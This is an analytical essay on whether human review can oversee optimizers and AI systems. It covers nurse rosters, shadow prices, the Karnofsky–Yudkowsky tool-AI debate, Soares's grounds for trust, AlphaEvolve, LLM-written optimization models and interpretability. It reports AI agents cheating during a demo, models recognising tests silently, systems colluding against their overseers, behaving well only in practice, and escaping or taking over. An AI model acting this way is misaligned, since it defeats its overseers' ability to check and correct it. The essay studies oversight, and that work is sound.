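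Replacing a senior's night with a junior's changes two assignments, so the scoring charge adds $60 to a swap that saves only $54, and the swap no longer pays. The charge preserves an unwritten rule only because the old roster followed it. It also blocks any real improvement worth less than $60 a swap, and it doesn't help a new ward with no old roster.

The head nurse's review depends heavily on what she is shown. She would spot the fault at once in a list of 28 unsupervised nights, but she might miss it if she saw only 180 shift assignments and a total cost.

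Feedback from use is also limited, because it protects other users only when developers correct an error before it reaches them. Drexler points out that if N copies of a system are in use and developers promptly correct each new error, any given copy has at most a 1/N chance of being the one that encounters it. With 200 hospitals, that is at most half a percent. But if all 200 publish their rosters on the same Monday, every roster could contain the fault before the first complaint arrives.

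Some decisions can't wait for the head nurse to review them. If someone calls in sick at five in the morning, the hospital may want the service to assign a replacement itself. The hospital could then add a hard limit, a rule that software enforces whatever the optimizer proposes. For example, the rule could require a senior nurse on every shift. Such a limit would be very effective, but somebody would have to think of the rule first.

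### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, so a system must first be shown to work in less critical tasks. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few handpicked inputs.

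On this view, owners will shut down and redesign a system that takes instructions too literally long before they trust it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and so ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips.

Even if caution is the general rule, some faulty systems will get through, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why adoption is slow, but hospitals had adopted the tool.

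They also reject requiring a person to approve every action. In most settings, they write, the person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the business loses out to a less safe competitor. They favor audits, monitoring that calls in a person when needed, circuit breakers that stop a system past a set threshold, and actions that people can reverse. The most defensible form of the view therefore has people review only selected outputs, whereas Anne Dantzig reviewed every menu. How well this works depends heavily on how well something else selects the outputs for people to review.

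They also don't claim that institutions always cope. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they describe social media as a case where market pressure and regulators arguably both fell short, partly because harms are so hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm. A bad roster is more like social media than like a bad crash, which gets investigated, because the roster's harm might show up only as slightly worse care at night.

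Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect slow human and organizational change to hold back AI's effects more than the technology does, though they want serious reform of the institutions involved. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, added that the framework applies unless and until there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

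Narayanan has also written that people don't have to be in the loop on every task, as long as the overall process has enough points where they can oversee it. He thinks this could fail in a fully closed loop of self-improvement, and he wants regulators to focus on that case. Drexler was less worried, since he thought people could guide and monitor fast recursive research from outside. So even people who think human control can last disagree about whether it would survive the automation of AI research.

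### Risks that Drexler accepts

Drexler does not present AI services as safe in themselves, and he warns that people could use them to build dangerous autonomous agents or to do deliberate harm. Review does not help when the reviewer wants the harmful result. He also expects seductive products that harm people who enjoy using them, and the person reviewing that output is likely to approve it too.

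Services working together could also start to behave like an agent nobody designed. Reviewers could miss this, because each might see a sensible output from one service and nobody would see the combination. He finds no bright line between agents and other systems, and calls for more research on how to avoid such behavior. He does not claim that any particular control measure is sufficient, and he says effective human oversight is not enough to prevent enormous problems.

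### The products of 2026

AI products in 2026 resemble Drexler's services in how companies organize them, but much less in what the underlying models can do. He expected an efficient translation system to be unable to plan a vehicle's route. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, developers can now easily build a translation product on top of a large language model, and the same model can also write software and plan a trip. One broad model has apparently been cheaper to build and sell than many narrow ones. The limits on such a product come mostly from the instructions, permissions and budget that a company sets for the model. These limits can work well, but they need enforcing, which would be unnecessary if the model lacked the abilities they restrict.

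Software engineering offers some evidence that people will stay involved. Narayanan observes that many companies still need their engineers even though AI now writes nearly all the code. He also reports concerns about code quality, long-term maintenance and burnout, so the engineers' presence doesn't show that they are catching the faults.

In May 2026, Google demonstrated an operating system built by AI. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues examined the demonstration for Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. A few dozen AI agents worked in specialized roles, one of them assigned to detect and prevent cheating, and the job cost $916.92. The division of labor and the built-in critic are close to what Drexler described. But Google reported that the final run needed no further guidance or corrections from a person, so nobody was choosing between options during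 it.

People exercised judgment before the final run, by writing a prompt of many thousands of lines and by reviewing at least one earlier run. In that earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so the team added safeguards and started again. Google didn't say how many attempts it made or whether anyone had to approve or fix something by hand during the final run, and it didn't release the code or logs.

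## The case that review does not carry over

Karnofsky's tool was safe because it only displayed its answer, which a person could review and reject. His critics think that displaying an answer is a hard problem, and that once a system is powerful enough, nobody can tell from the display whether a plan is good or disastrous. They mostly have in mind AI that could change the course of history, so it is not obvious how much of their case applies to a service that plans rosters.

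### Displaying a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He wrote that Karnofsky had not explained how his short program would do four things: understand what the user wants, predict what actions would do, find a good action without trying them all, and explain the result. For the last of these, Karnofsky had written only a single command to report the best action.

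The way a system searches affects how easily people can trace its mistakes. Dantzig's program found the exact optimum, so he could trace the 500 gallons of vinegar it recommended back to a zero in his data. Yudkowsky pointed out that a route planner can't check every route and may use an approximate method called weighted A*, which guarantees only that its route takes no more than a known multiple of the shortest possible time. If the multiple is 1.2 and the fastest route takes 50 minutes, the planner could return any route that takes up to an hour, depending on details of the search. He expected AI's answers to open-ended problems to be much further from the optimum. Those answers would depend partly on the objective and partly on what the system could easily invent, so a strange plan wouldn't necessarily indicate an error in the objective.

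Even a complete record of the reasoning may not help. If someone asks why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Yudkowsky's other example was a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer. In 2012, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold into the right shape. This example is weaker now, because programs such as AlphaFold can predict many protein shapes and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. But AlphaFold is also an opaque model, and knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know that it cures anything.

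A developer could add understandability to the objective, but Yudkowsky thought this would cause new problems because the system would then optimize its explanations too. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system tells him that he will certainly die soon. It has predicted that he will kill himself when he hears this, which ends the disease at no cost. Scoring the system on the accuracy of the patient's beliefs would not prevent this, since the forecast comes true. If the score depended only on the outcome, the system might tell him something false because believing it would lead him to act in a way that produces that outcome.

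In the comments, Karnofsky suggested a more precise test case based on AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. His program would compute the best policy by AIXI's formula. It would then print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures that don't optimize anything. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program and run it again until the policy looked safe, much as Dantzig did with his menus.

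Yudkowsky replied that AIXI makes predictions with a vast collection of programs, which might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or anything else that fits the data, and that nobody would know how to translate these representations into English. He also thought that questions about a plan's effects were harder than they looked, because the person asking means the effects that matter. Suppose a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A system without the information that people value music might leave the loss out of its summary, while a system that listed every change to every file would make the loss hard to find.

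This is probably his best argument, and it applies to modest systems too. Any display has to leave out most of a plan's effects, so someone has to decide which matter, and that person can overlook the same thing the specification missed. The hospital's roster service might well leave out seniority for this reason.

Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He also wrote that he had tried to work out exactly what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions but had not made much progress.

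### Reference class tennis

Karnofsky agreed that these problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but he thought ordinary software had repeatedly dealt with them. Google Maps predicts travel times well from limited inputs. He could make no sense of a dump of its calculations, but its map shows him the suggested route and the reasons for it. Developers build interfaces like this, try them and improve them. Karnofsky thought this was faster and safer than trying to prove a program safe before running it, and he asked why AGI should be different.

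Yudkowsky was wary of this way of arguing, which he called "reference class tennis". A reference class is a set of past cases used to predict a new one. The economist Robin Hanson compares AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it to technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate. Their forecasts are very different. Yudkowsky later listed three signs of reference class tennis: each participant favors a different class, the new case is less like the old ones than they are like each other, and participants cite their class in a tone meant to end the discussion.

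He also offered the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, as a counterexample to Google Maps. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its programmers had good interfaces for finding out. He found it plausible that AGI would need different methods from normal software, but he wanted examples of existing algorithms that people could not develop by building and inspecting them. One reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Another pointed out that even cryptography with a much-checked proof can fail, for instance when the time a chip takes to run it reveals the key.

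A third reader complained that Yudkowsky was doing the same thing, since insisting on low-level details conveniently excludes evidence about how similar things have turned out. The criticism is fair, because nobody had an AGI to examine in 2012 and Yudkowsky's own examples included a chess computer.

The dispute matters here because "reviewers caught absurd plans in operations research, so they will catch them in AI" is the kind of argument Yudkowsky distrusts. The strength of that argument depends on why review worked. When a neural network proposes a roster for a head nurse to sign, the process can still move slowly, offer a short list of options and let the nurse refuse. The network differs from a linear program mainly in being opaque, so the analogy is fairly good. The analogy is much weaker for a system that invents new proteins.

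By 2016 Karnofsky was less confident about tools. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he explained that deep learning seemed to make the transparency he had expected extremely hard to achieve, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

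### Point 30

Yudkowsky gave a more general argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The research institute MIRI later published a version of the list as *AGI Ruin*. Point 30 concerns what he calls a pivotal act, a step large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky argues that if people can't already carry out such an act, an AI that can must know something they don't, at the very least that a certain series of actions brings about the desired result. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything those actions would do. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. He adds that if people could fully predict the effects of an AI's plans in some domain, the AI would have to be much weaker than people there.

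Elsewhere in the list, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. This person could see the whole design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody has told them about.

Point 30 moves rather quickly from being unable to find a plan to being unable to check it. Few people could quickly find the two prime factors of 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. A reviewer also needs to establish only that a plan will do nothing unacceptable, not predict everything it will do. But multiplication settles the factoring question completely, and plans rarely have such a test. According to point 29 of the list, an AGI's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their real consequences.

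Specialists disagree about this step. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team rated Yudkowsky's points. They largely agreed that a powerful AI would search options people can't foresee, but point 30 was among the most controversial. One member rejected it because checking an output is easier than producing one, and another rejected it because it focuses on pivotal acts. A comment on point 29 suggested that people might be able to evaluate an AI's reasoning when they can't evaluate the consequences directly.

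Drexler would give the reviewer an AI critic. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate against the people they work for. For example, the system that designs something could hide in it a promise to share the gains with the system that checks it. Drexler thought such arrangements would be fragile. Scalable oversight means supervising, often with AI help, systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress with these methods in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI lab using them in production.

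### Three reasons to trust a system

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, imagined someone about to launch an AGI who is at least 50 percent confident that it will carry out a pivotal act with a good result, and asked what could justify that confidence. The person might have evaluated the system's output, for example by reviewing its plan in advance. They might understand its cognition well enough to know which options it considered and why. Or they might rely on precedent, because they had run it on many similar tasks and corrected the mistakes.

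These grounds resemble the safeguards in Dantzig's story. Evaluating output is review, understanding cognition requires a readable model, and precedent is roughly equivalent to a trial run. Soares does not draw this comparison, and it is inexact because Dantzig tasted the bouillon his menu prescribed, whereas precedent shows only how a system did on other tasks.

Soares thinks all three would fail for a pivotal act. To show why people couldn't evaluate the output, he describes a plan that is an enormous string of digits for controlling a machine's motors. People decode it and find instructions for making DNA that supposedly codes for a protein factory, which could be used to build a general-purpose factory at the molecular scale. They would struggle to confirm that the plan does this and nothing else.

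He also writes that a real plan is "less like a story and more like a tree". An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and then decide what to make. When people approve this plan, most of the important choices are still to come and will depend on the results. Approving it means trusting the system's judgment, so people would need to understand how it thinks.

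Soares doubts that they can, because developers train neural networks instead of designing them piece by piece. He also expects trouble by default, because some of the same harmful means would be useful to systems with many different goals. But he considers this his weakest objection and notes that many researchers are working on the problem.

Soares knows of no pivotal act with safe versions that people could practice on first. He thinks a system able to carry out such an act could probably tell practice from the real thing, and would have a reason to behave well until the practice ended.

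Soares assumes throughout that an early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Many people in his field expect a slower transition. He admits that he can't picture one concretely and isn't a good person to say where confidence would come from in that case. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that people can already work step by step on overseeing superhuman systems.

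*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Soares about learning from behavior, because he thinks that if people can rule out that a system is deliberately misleading them, they could learn a great deal from how it behaves, even without much insight into how it works.

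### A textbook by the AI

One reader objected that an AI's output could be a textbook on how to build safe AI, which a group of smart people could study for months, checking for loopholes, before doing the building themselves. Another reader replied that the group might not be able to tell a genuine textbook from a manipulative imitation, since most people have found an argument compelling and realized much later that it was wrong.

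Reviewers can miss a flaw even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years before one of them found a flaw in it, though the result itself is true.

Yudkowsky has written that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He therefore seems to accept that people could use a genuine textbook, and the difficulty is knowing whether it is genuine. The first reader conceded that the idea wouldn't work in practice, because an AI able to write the textbook could probably also escape and take over.

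A textbook is much easier to check than a string of motor commands because people can test its claims one at a time. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models, such as deception. Researchers measured the results, including on a model 4.5 times as large, so they didn't have to judge the ideas by reading them.

That approach needs a clear measure of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much research on making AI safe has no such measure and that human judgment of this research is systematically flawed. They expect AI systems doing the research to make undetected errors, even if no system is trying to sabotage it.

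Someone else in the discussion suggested accepting only the kinds of plan that people can reliably check. One way to do this is to use AI only for small, familiar tasks. The risk is that people will sometimes be wrong about which kinds of plan they can reliably check.

### A roster, a price list and a software patch

Many of these arguments lose their force when the task is small.

| Premise | Four-week roster | Weekly price list | Software patch |
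|---|---|---|---|
| The plan relies on knowledge that people lack | Rarely | Sometimes, about customers | Sometimes, about old code |
| The effects are hard to predict | Somewhat | Yes, but sales figures soon arrive | Yes, when users do unexpected things |
| Important choices come after approval | No | No, if prices stay fixed all week | No, if the code is final |
| People can't practice safely | No | No | Usually no |
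| Nobody can read the model's reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, though people can read the patch |
| The display may omit what matters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The roster is the easiest case for review. The head nurse can see all 180 shift assignments before she signs, and none of them depend on later events. A ward also goes through 13 four-week rosters a year and can correct most mistakes in the next one. However, if the hospital lets the service replace sick nurses by itself, she is also approving replacements that it has not chosen yet.

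Soares worries that a system might behave well only during practice. That risk depends more on the model than on the task. A company may build its roster service on a general-purpose model that can recognize a test, although it's hard to see what such a model would gain by cheating on a roster.

Yudkowsky's argument about displays applies fully even to small tasks. Suppose a hurricane is coming, which raises demand for bottled water, and a pharmacy's pricing service predicts that the pharmacy will sell 300 − 30p bottles that day at a price of p dollars. Each bottle costs the pharmacy $1, so its profit is (p − 1)(300 − 30p), which is highest at $5.50. The pharmacy would then make $607.50, compared with $240 at its usual price of $2. The owner would never knowingly raise the price of water in an emergency, but $5.50 isn't an absurd price, and she could easily approve it if the screen shows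 only prices and profits. She would need no special knowledge to see the problem once someone mentioned the hurricane.

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, makes a related argument that requires neither a huge task nor a superhuman system. He believes that most of the things in his house, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, have faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice these faults when he bought the products because he didn't know what to look for, so the makers had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same trouble. By contrast, he thinks Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, regards checking as generally easy.

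Wentworth's evidence is mostly his own impression, and he acknowledges that a proper test would be costly. One reader had the opposite experience. When he looked into popular products, he usually found clever features he hadn't noticed before. Even if Wentworth is right, a refrigerator with hidden faults still keeps food cold. His argument gives good reason to expect mediocre rosters that nobody questions, but much less reason to expect catastrophic ones.

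A software patch falls between the roster and Soares's plans. It is a kind of tree, because it contains instructions for situations that haven't arisen yet. But all of its branches are in the code before anyone approves it, and people can run it on a copy of the system first. A reviewer who doesn't understand part of it can ask for a simpler version. As one of Wentworth's readers observed, the more dangerous errors are in code that a reviewer wrongly feels sure about. Security holes are often like this, because the program works normally until someone attacks it.

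When there are too many patches to judge one by one, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people review the decisions and contracts (short statements of what the code must do) against which software checks each patch. This would make review manageable again because there are far fewer contracts than patches, but it relies on people to write down everything they care about. If no contract requires the program to delete customers' card numbers after a sale, a patch can satisfy every contract and still keep the numbers.

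## Whether a reviewer can see why an output was chosen

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much people can learn from a display of a system's answer. A small linear program gives them little to disagree about, because a reviewer can see every constraint that shaped the plan and calculate how much relaxing each one would improve the result. AI systems vary widely in how much of this a reviewer can do, and even an opaque model can sometimes produce something as readable as a linear program.

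### A workshop with full drying racks

In a readable model, a reviewer can question each constraint separately. She can ask who set the limit and whether it still applies, then remove it and solve the problem again. She can also enter a plan she prefers and find out which limit rules it out or how much it would cost.

Shadow prices (the dual values in the NEOS Guide's diet problem) help a reviewer see more quickly why an output was chosen. They show how much the optimal result would change if a given limit were raised by one unit, but they hold only for small changes.

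Suppose a furniture workshop earns $60 on each table and $100 on each cabinet. A table takes one hour of carpentry, a cabinet takes three, and each takes one hour to paint. The workshop has 90 hours of carpentry and 50 hours of painting a week. If x is the number of tables and y the number of cabinets, the program is to maximize 60x + 100y subject to x + 3y ≤ 90 and x + y ≤ 50. The optimum is 30 tables and 20 cabinets, for a profit of $3,800.

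Nothing about this plan looks odd. A manager who would rather make 40 tables and 10 cabinets can check that the workshop has enough hours to make them and that they would earn $400 less than this plan.

Let u be the shadow price of an hour of carpentry and v that of an hour of painting. At this optimum, the hours that go into each product must be worth what the product earns, so u + v = 60 and 3u + v = 100. An extra hour of carpentry is therefore worth $20, and an extra hour of painting is worth $40.

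The $40 surprises the foreman because he paid a painter for extra hours last spring and the workshop produced no more than before. Wet furniture already filled the drying racks, and the model has no constraint on rack space. A table takes up two spaces and a cabinet one. The plan needs 80 spaces a week, but the racks can provide only 70.

Adding the constraint 2x + y ≤ 70 changes the optimum to 24 tables and 22 cabinets, for a profit of $3,640. Painting now has four hours to spare, so its shadow price is zero, which agrees with what the foreman saw last spring. One more rack space would increase profit by $16.

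Like the dual values in the diet, the shadow prices could not show which constraint was missing. They helped because the foreman could compare them with something he knew. If he had never paid for the extra painting, $40 an hour might have looked reasonable to him.

### When the pieces must be whole

The workshop can't sell half a cabinet, so the number of cabinets must be a whole number. A program that requires some or all of its variables to be whole numbers is called an integer program, and its answers are harder to explain.

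If the original model, without the racks, has one more hour of painting, the linear program's best plan is 31.5 tables and 19.5 cabinets, which earns $40 more. When the plan must use whole pieces, no single shadow price describes the painting limit. The first extra hour adds only $20, with a best plan of 32 tables and 19 cabinets, and a second adds another $60 by allowing 33 tables and 19 cabinets.

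Solvers usually prove that a whole-number plan is optimal by splitting the problem into cases, such as at most 19 cabinets or at least 20. They discard any case that can't contain a better plan than the best one found so far. The full reason for the answer is the tree of discarded cases, which nobody could read for a large problem.

Real integer programs can be very large. *OptSkills* (2026) describes a set of 223 test problems, based on real ones, that can have from a thousand to a million variables and constraints. The constraints in such programs often repeat a few rules, such as the same rule applied to every nurse on every day, so an analyst may still be able to read and question the rules. But tracing one nurse's Tuesday night shift back to the rules that caused it can be hopeless.

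Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and operations researchers were working with partly readable models long before anyone offered them a neural network.

### An opaque search for a readable rule

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that writes and improves computer programs, shows that an opaque search can produce a readable result. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system prompts two of Google's Gemini language models to write candidate programs, a fast model that supplies many ideas and a stronger one that supplies better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the programs automatically and stores them in a database. An evolutionary algorithm then picks which of them to include in later prompts.

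Google used this process to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centers. The process produced a simple rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, so it had been tested in real work as well as by automatic scoring.

Google DeepMind valued the rule's readable code as well as its performance, saying that people can interpret the code, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. If a job ends up on an unsuitable machine, an engineer can follow the calculation to find out why and change the line responsible. She can also work out what the rule would do with a job nobody has submitted yet. She can do all this without knowing how Gemini produced the rule, which supports Drexler's view that people can control an opaque system through its outputs.

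But the code does not show why this rule beat the other candidates. It won because it scored best, so a gap in the scoring could produce a faulty rule with clear code. Suppose the scoring counted wasted capacity but ignored power supplies, and the winning rule tended to put every copy of a customer's website on machines that share one supply. Each line of the rule might make sense by itself. An engineer would have to notice that power supplies were missing from the rule, much as a reviewer of Brewer's war models would have had to notice that the models' Europe had no cities, though such an omission is easier to spot in a short rule.

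People can sometimes safely use a design they find strange. AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, removing unnecessary bits, and the new version had to pass tests confirming that it still worked correctly. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year in public view, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes another circuit as counterintuitive but so efficient that Google built it into its next generation of chips. Engineers can state exactly what an arithmetic circuit must do, so they can check a strange one without understanding why it is efficient. Being able to read a data center's scheduling rule matters more, because nobody can state everything the rule must do.

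### A learned model inside the scheduler

Borg also contains a learned model that predicts how long virtual machines will last, and its predictions affect where jobs go. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. A large data center has to place new ones several times a second.

*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports that about 88 percent of virtual machines last less than an hour, but together these use only 2 percent of the resources. The placement of the few long-lived ones therefore has a large effect on efficiency. One of them in the wrong place can stop Google from emptying a server and using it for a system update or a very large job.

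The model estimates a probability for each possible lifetime of a virtual machine and revises these estimates as the machine runs. At the start, the expected lifetime is 0.2 days. If the machine is still running after one day, the model predicts that it will last another 4 days on average, and after 7 days, another 10.

An older scoring function combines these predictions to rank the available servers. It ranks a server higher if its virtual machines should all finish at about the same time, since the server will then be empty. The learned model therefore strongly influences the decision but does not make it alone.

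Google compiled the model into the scheduler, where a typical prediction takes 9 microseconds. No person can review placements at that speed, so engineers reviewed the model beforehand, testing and releasing it as they would any other change to the scheduler's code. Worah and Maas report that the share of empty servers rose by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points in pilots and wider use. A one-point increase usually saves about 1 percent of a cluster's capacity.

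An engineer can see from the scoring function that a virtual machine went to a certain server because the virtual machines there should finish together. The reason for that prediction may be much harder to find. Some kinds of learned model are far easier to interpret than a large neural network, but Worah and Maas don't specify which kind Google uses.

The missing half matters less here than elsewhere because events soon show whether each prediction was right. If the model predicts that a virtual machine will run for ten more days and it stops after two, the engineers can record an error of eight days. They can compare errors across customers and job types without knowing what caused them. Frequent revision also limits the harm from any one mistake.

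This works because a virtual machine's lifetime is a matter of fact. But how many of a hospital's virtual machines may safely share one server depends on what people want, and records of past lifetimes can't settle it. A limit like that belongs in the scoring function or in a hard constraint, where people can read it. If Google had trained one opaque model to pick the server outright, reviewers would have no obvious place to look for the limit.

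### Optimization models written by AI

A company can also have a language model write the optimization model and then solve it with ordinary software. This could save a lot of work, since traditionally specialists turn a manager's description of the problem into mathematics and programmers then write the code. A reviewer can read the resulting model as easily as one written by an analyst, and if it is a linear program, it has shadow prices too.

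The code may describe the wrong problem. *SemOPT* calls this a semantic error, and users get no warning of it because the code still runs.

*OptArgus* has the most detailed count of such errors. Its team gave 484 problems to 13 language models, and operations research experts checked all 6,292 results. Depending on the model, 14.9 to 86.6 percent of the results contained an error. The highest rate came from a small model whose code often didn't match its own mathematics. Constraint errors, including omitted and wrongly written constraints, affected 3.1 to 33.7 percent of each model's results and about 9 percent overall.

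Even among results with the correct optimal value, the experts found modeling errors in 1.0 to 31.1 percent, depending on the language model.

For example, if the workshop's racks had 90 spaces instead of 70, a model that omitted the rack limit would return the same plan and profit as a complete one. But if the profit on a cabinet then fell to $50, the incomplete model would switch to 50 tables, which need 100 spaces. A firm that accepted the model because it reproduced last month's best plan would discover the omission only after prices changed.

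These rates are too high for the strongest current models on problems of this size. The study left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few errors to study, though *OptArgus* notes that they can still fail on harder problems.

Language models are much less accurate on harder problems. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) gives the best reported accuracy as 97.3 percent on simple linear programs, 57 percent on real industrial problems and 31.1 percent on retail problems with many interacting constraints. *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that more complicated wording hardly affected accuracy, but adding even simple constraints lowered it substantially. The paper attributes this to language models relying on familiar textbook versions of a problem. If that is right, the constraints they are most likely to omit are those specific to a particular business,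 which an outside reviewer is also unlikely to know about.

Most of these tests concern limits that the problem description states or implies. They show little about whether a language model would take the drying racks into account if nobody mentioned them. It might well do so, because it was trained on text about paint, whereas Dantzig's program could not have done anything similar.

There is much less evidence on whether people notice the errors. The experts who checked the 6,292 results could compare each one with a version that other experts had certified as correct, which an analyst would not have in ordinary work. The survey provides indirect evidence. It reports that 15 to 54 percent of the reference answers in these benchmarks are wrong, so the people who prepared and published them must have missed many errors.

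Software doesn't reliably notice faulty models either. *Opt-Verifier* attributes 51.8 percent of errors on one benchmark and 40.0 percent on another to failures in debugging an incorrect model. The checker in *OptArgus* divides the work among AI agents that specialize in the objective, variables, constraints or code. Its F1 score was 0.617, compared with 0.521 for a single AI agent doing the whole job. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faulty results a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are right. If the two shares were equal, the specialized checker would find about 62 percent of faulty results, and about 38 percent of its alarms would be false.

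When the experts had certified a model as correct, the specialized checker raised no alarm 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent for the single agent. That makes the checker useful as a second opinion, and a stronger language model would probably do better in the same role. But an analyst who took the lack of an alarm as approval would accept many faulty models.

### Looking inside the network

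When a neural network produces the plan itself, there may be no code or list of constraints to read. The reasons for the plan are somewhere in the network's internal activity, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe an ambitious hope for the field of reading a network as people read a computer program. One obstacle is that a single neuron can contribute to several parts of the computation. Researchers can re-describe the network using cleaner components, but the connections between these can still mislead. For example, two components that are never active together may have a strong connection that looks important but does nothing useful. The foreman would have a similar problem if the model of his workshop were full of constraints on products he never makes.

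An explanation can also look convincing and mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives.

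Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One reason for the hurry is that people have been relying on the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, and a reviewer may see less and less of a model's reasoning there. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

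Translating a model's internal activity into words has already proved useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One copy describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a good description has to contain information about the activity.

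The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, but they became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed that someone was testing it but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

Anthropic says that techniques of this kind make unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that directly inspect a model's internal activity, so these methods are presumably still unfinished.

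Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the obstacles to a full explanation are less serious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. From preliminary checks of one language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron responses have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A similar project he began at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons.

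If he is right, large networks may come to resemble large integer programs, in which a person can understand each part but still be unable to trace a decision through all of them. That would be a big improvement, and it would help most with finding considerations that a system uses but shouldn't, such as a belief that someone is testing it. A missing consideration is harder to find because it leaves no activity to translate. To discover that the hospital's roster service leaves out seniority, a reviewer would have to think to look for it.

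### Asking for the rules

If an optimizer's output is itself a readable rule or model, a reviewer can examine it without understanding the optimizer. An engineer can work out what the Borg rule will do, and an analyst can question an AI-written linear program line by line. A finished roster is readable in a weaker sense, because it shows the head nurse who works on which night but not which limits led to it or what drawbacks the alternatives would have had.

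She can recover some of this by experiment. Suppose she asks the service for another roster with a senior nurse on every night, and the new roster costs $1,512 more. She then knows what that requirement costs without looking inside the system, which is roughly what she would have learned from a shadow price.

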